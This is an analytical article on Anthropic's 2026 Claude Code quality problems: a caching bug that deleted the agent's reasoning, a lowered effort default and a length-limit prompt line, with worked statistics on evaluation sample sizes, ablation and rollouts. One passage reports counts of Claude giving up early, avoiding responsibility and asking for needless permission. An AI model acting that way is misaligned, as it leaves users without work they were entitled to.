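The second change involved prompt caching. Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far with every request, and Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy to make the next request cheaper and faster. They discard the copy after an idle period, so a returning user has to pay for the whole conversation to be processed again. Anthropic planned to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

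A bug caused the deletion to happen on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept only its latest block of reasoning, so it continued editing files without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change was meant to save tokens, but it wasted them because each deletion forced the servers to process the conversation again. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

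The code passed human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions.

Idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, are common for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions he had left idle for an hour or more, and estimated that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

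A test suite that starts every task in a new session would never trigger this bug, however many tasks it contained. A single test would catch it if it moved the session's clock forward by more than an hour, sent three messages, and checked that the third request still contained the model's reasoning about the first.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless changes Opus 4.7 would also have flagged.

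### Why the complaints looked like ordinary variation

Claude Code's faults affected different users at different times, and Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. In April 2025, by contrast, all ChatGPT users had received the same update, and they exposed the chatbot's flattery over a single weekend.

An invented example shows how a breakdown could separate two of the faults. The table gives complaints per 1,000 sessions.

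| Version and session | High effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Before 26 March, never idle for an hour | 20 | 26 |
| Before 26 March, idle for over an hour | 20 | 26 |
| From 26 March, never idle for an hour | 20 | 26 |
| From 26 March, idle for over an hour | 60 | 66 |

Medium effort adds 6 complaints in every row. The bug adds 40, but only in idle sessions on the new version. If half the sessions use medium effort, half run the new version and a tenth have been idle, the overall complaint rate rises only from 20 to 25, which a team could easily dismiss as normal variation.

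The breakdown also makes the bug much easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 25 from a rate of 20, a team needs about 13,800 sessions in each group. Distinguishing 60 from 20 takes about 370 in each. The rows for the old version provide a baseline, since people who resume long sessions may do harder work and complain more on any version. A team that checks many groups will see some differences by chance, so it should confirm any suspicious difference on new sessions.

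A single detail in a user's complaint can rule out a possible cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, who found Claude Code sloppy even with effort set to the maximum. The lower default effort can't explain that, but the deleted reasoning could if he had resumed idle sessions.

The user's subscription would have been another useful detail. Anthropic's quality report gives one start date and one end date for medium effort, but the release notes are more specific. The 4 March notes list medium effort for Max and Team subscribers using Opus 4.6. The 7 April notes list a return to high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people paying through the API or a cloud provider. The April notes don't mention Pro or Max, so individual subscribers may have waited longer.

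The ratings were noisy. In April Anthropic fixed faults that let users answer a feedback survey by accident, for example by typing a digit at the end of a prompt. Fixing these faults during the incident could have changed the average rating even if the agent had stayed the same.

Changes in logging can also look like changes in behaviour. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 sessions, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She concluded that Claude was reasoning less and had begun editing files before reading enough of them. Cherny answered that a recent update had hidden the reasoning from the stored transcripts without reducing it. His objection applies to her estimate of how much Claude reasoned, but not to her counts of its actions. Those counts include cases of Claude giving up early, avoiding responsibility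 or asking for needless permission, which rose from none to about ten a day after early March, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*.

InfoQ's summary matches her findings to all three changes, but the dates don't fully support this. Her analysis was public by 14 April, before Anthropic introduced the length limit. The fall in reasoning that she dated to late February also came before the lower default. Cherny mentioned another possible cause, a February change that let the model decide how long to think.

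Some users may also have become harder to please, as Chatbot Arena's voters seem to have done. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported this theory a week before Anthropic confirmed the faults. The theory could still explain complaints that those faults didn't cause.

Complaints also depend on someone watching the agent's work. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a programmer notices poor work while using the agent, but an automated pipeline may carry it through several more tasks before anyone sees it.

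### How many tasks it takes to detect a small drop

Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which helps with hard problems but uses more tokens. The instruction allowed up to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a "3% drop" for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say whether this means three percentage points or 3% of the original score.

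Drops this small are easy to miss. Suppose the old version passes 70% of tasks and the new one 67%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which is the test's power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version runs on its own random tasks, each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750 tasks

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 500 tasks per version, the team would detect the drop about 17% of the time. If "3%" means a relative drop, from 70% to 67.9%, each version needs about 7,600 tasks.

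Running both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers, because neither can get an easier set by luck. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail show no difference between them, so the noise comes only from tasks with different results. Suppose the new version fails 6% of all tasks where the old one passed and passes 3% where the old one failed. Then

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 + 0.03) / 0.03² ≈ 780 tasks

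The saving depends on how consistent the agent is. If random variation between runs raised the share of different results from 9% to 22%, the team would need about 1,900 tasks. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this variation.

Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of its evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether the earlier tests had too few tasks or the wrong kind. A broader set found the drop, which suggests that the earlier tests left out some of the work that the limit harmed.

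The result could also be a false alarm. If a team runs 20 independent evaluations of a harmless change, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant drop. The drop appeared for two models on the same evaluation, which makes a false alarm less likely, but Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or whether the drop was significant.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

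Anthropic found the drop through ablation, which means removing a line from the prompt and measuring what changes. This can reveal harm that a test of the line alone would miss. Suppose a prompt contains the length limit and a second instruction not to explain plans:

| Lines in the prompt | Score if the harm needs both lines | Score if either line is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 70% |
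| Length limit only | 70% | 67% |
| Second line only | 70% | 67% |
| Both | 67% | 67% |

In the middle column, adding the length limit to an empty prompt doesn't change the score, but removing it from the full prompt raises the score by three points. The real limit may have worked this way, since Anthropic writes that it hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes. In the last column, removing either line alone leaves the score at 67%, so both look harmless, and the team would have to remove them together to find the problem.

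Ablating a 40-line prompt one line at a time on 780 tasks takes about 32,000 runs per model, including the runs with the full prompt. Smaller subsets like Meta's would require fewer runs but could detect only larger drops. A team could use them to pick out suspicious lines, then test those on more tasks.

### Which remedies Anthropic had promised before

Anthropic had published a similar explanation seven months earlier. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run the company's models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. The third, which an earlier workaround had been hiding, sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

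These faults overlapped too. The routing error began on 5 August 2025 and affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A small error rate per request can affect many users. If every request had the same independent 0.8% chance of an error, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one.

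Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints spiked on the day of the traffic change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported.

| | Promised in September 2025 | Promised in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | More sensitive tests that separate working systems from broken ones | A broad set of tests for each model whenever the system prompt changes |
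| Checking what users receive | Continuous tests on live systems | More staff using the exact public version |
| Finding causes | Better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting privacy | Better automated code review, more ablations and tools for auditing prompts |
| Releasing changes | A check for unexpected characters | Waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality |

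Both columns list better evaluations and closer checks on what users receive. This repetition doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its earlier promises. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products, while the API worked normally, so continuous tests that sent requests straight to the API would have passed. To catch the faults, the tests would have had to run through the public version of Claude Code, including sessions left idle.

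In a gradual rollout, a team gives a change to a few users before expanding it. This wasn't entirely new, since Anthropic was already releasing infrastructure changes to small groups first in 2025. If the team chooses the users at random, the rollout is also an A/B test, and news coverage of the complaints should affect users with and without the change about equally. The team has to wait long enough for a fault to appear before expanding the rollout, and an hour would be too short to expose a bug that starts after an hour of inactivity.

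### How Anthropic handled the complaints

Anthropic's early answers focused on the effort setting. When Axios asked about the complaints for a 16 April article, the company pointed to a 6 March post in which Cherny explained how to change that setting. On 10 April, Anthropic had fixed a bug that deleted the agent's reasoning and could make it forgetful, but that day's release notes list dozens of fixes without describing the bug.

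*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" and had cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but criticised Anthropic for taking a month. Anthropic denied being secretive and told Nolan that it had fully documented the causes and released the fixes.

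LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need to hear about a problem while it is happening. Anthropic had announced the lower default, so the "silence" in the title isn't quite fair. The argument is stronger for the deleted reasoning, which Anthropic explained almost two weeks after fixing the problem. During the 2025 incidents, the company had posted short notices before its full report. Willison reproduced one that identified the 56.5-hour period when Opus 4.1 had been worse.

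Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denied this and wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That may be true of the models, but Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse results when it lowered the default level of reasoning. Less reasoning also uses less computing power, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, so the suspicion was reasonable. However, nobody has published evidence that Anthropic made any of the three changes to save computing power.

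Some of the evidence against Claude Code was weak too. Kennedy's team measured a 47% drop in code quality, but Nolan gives no details of the method. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. Those figures differ by only one percentage point, and they compare two models rather than Claude Code before and after the changes.

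InfoQ describes a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief remained after Anthropic removed the length limit, and who got better results by countering them. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the phrases the user quoted don't match the line Anthropic removed, and one person's improvement isn't a controlled test.

As of early November 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have published another quality report of this kind. Its release notes show it was still working on the cost of idle sessions. In late October, more of its apps gained a feature that summarises very long idle conversations and uses the summary if the cached copy has expired. On 4 November, Anthropic announced that some conversations begun on older versions could lose their earlier reasoning when users resumed them, so this time users could read about the possible loss in the release notes.
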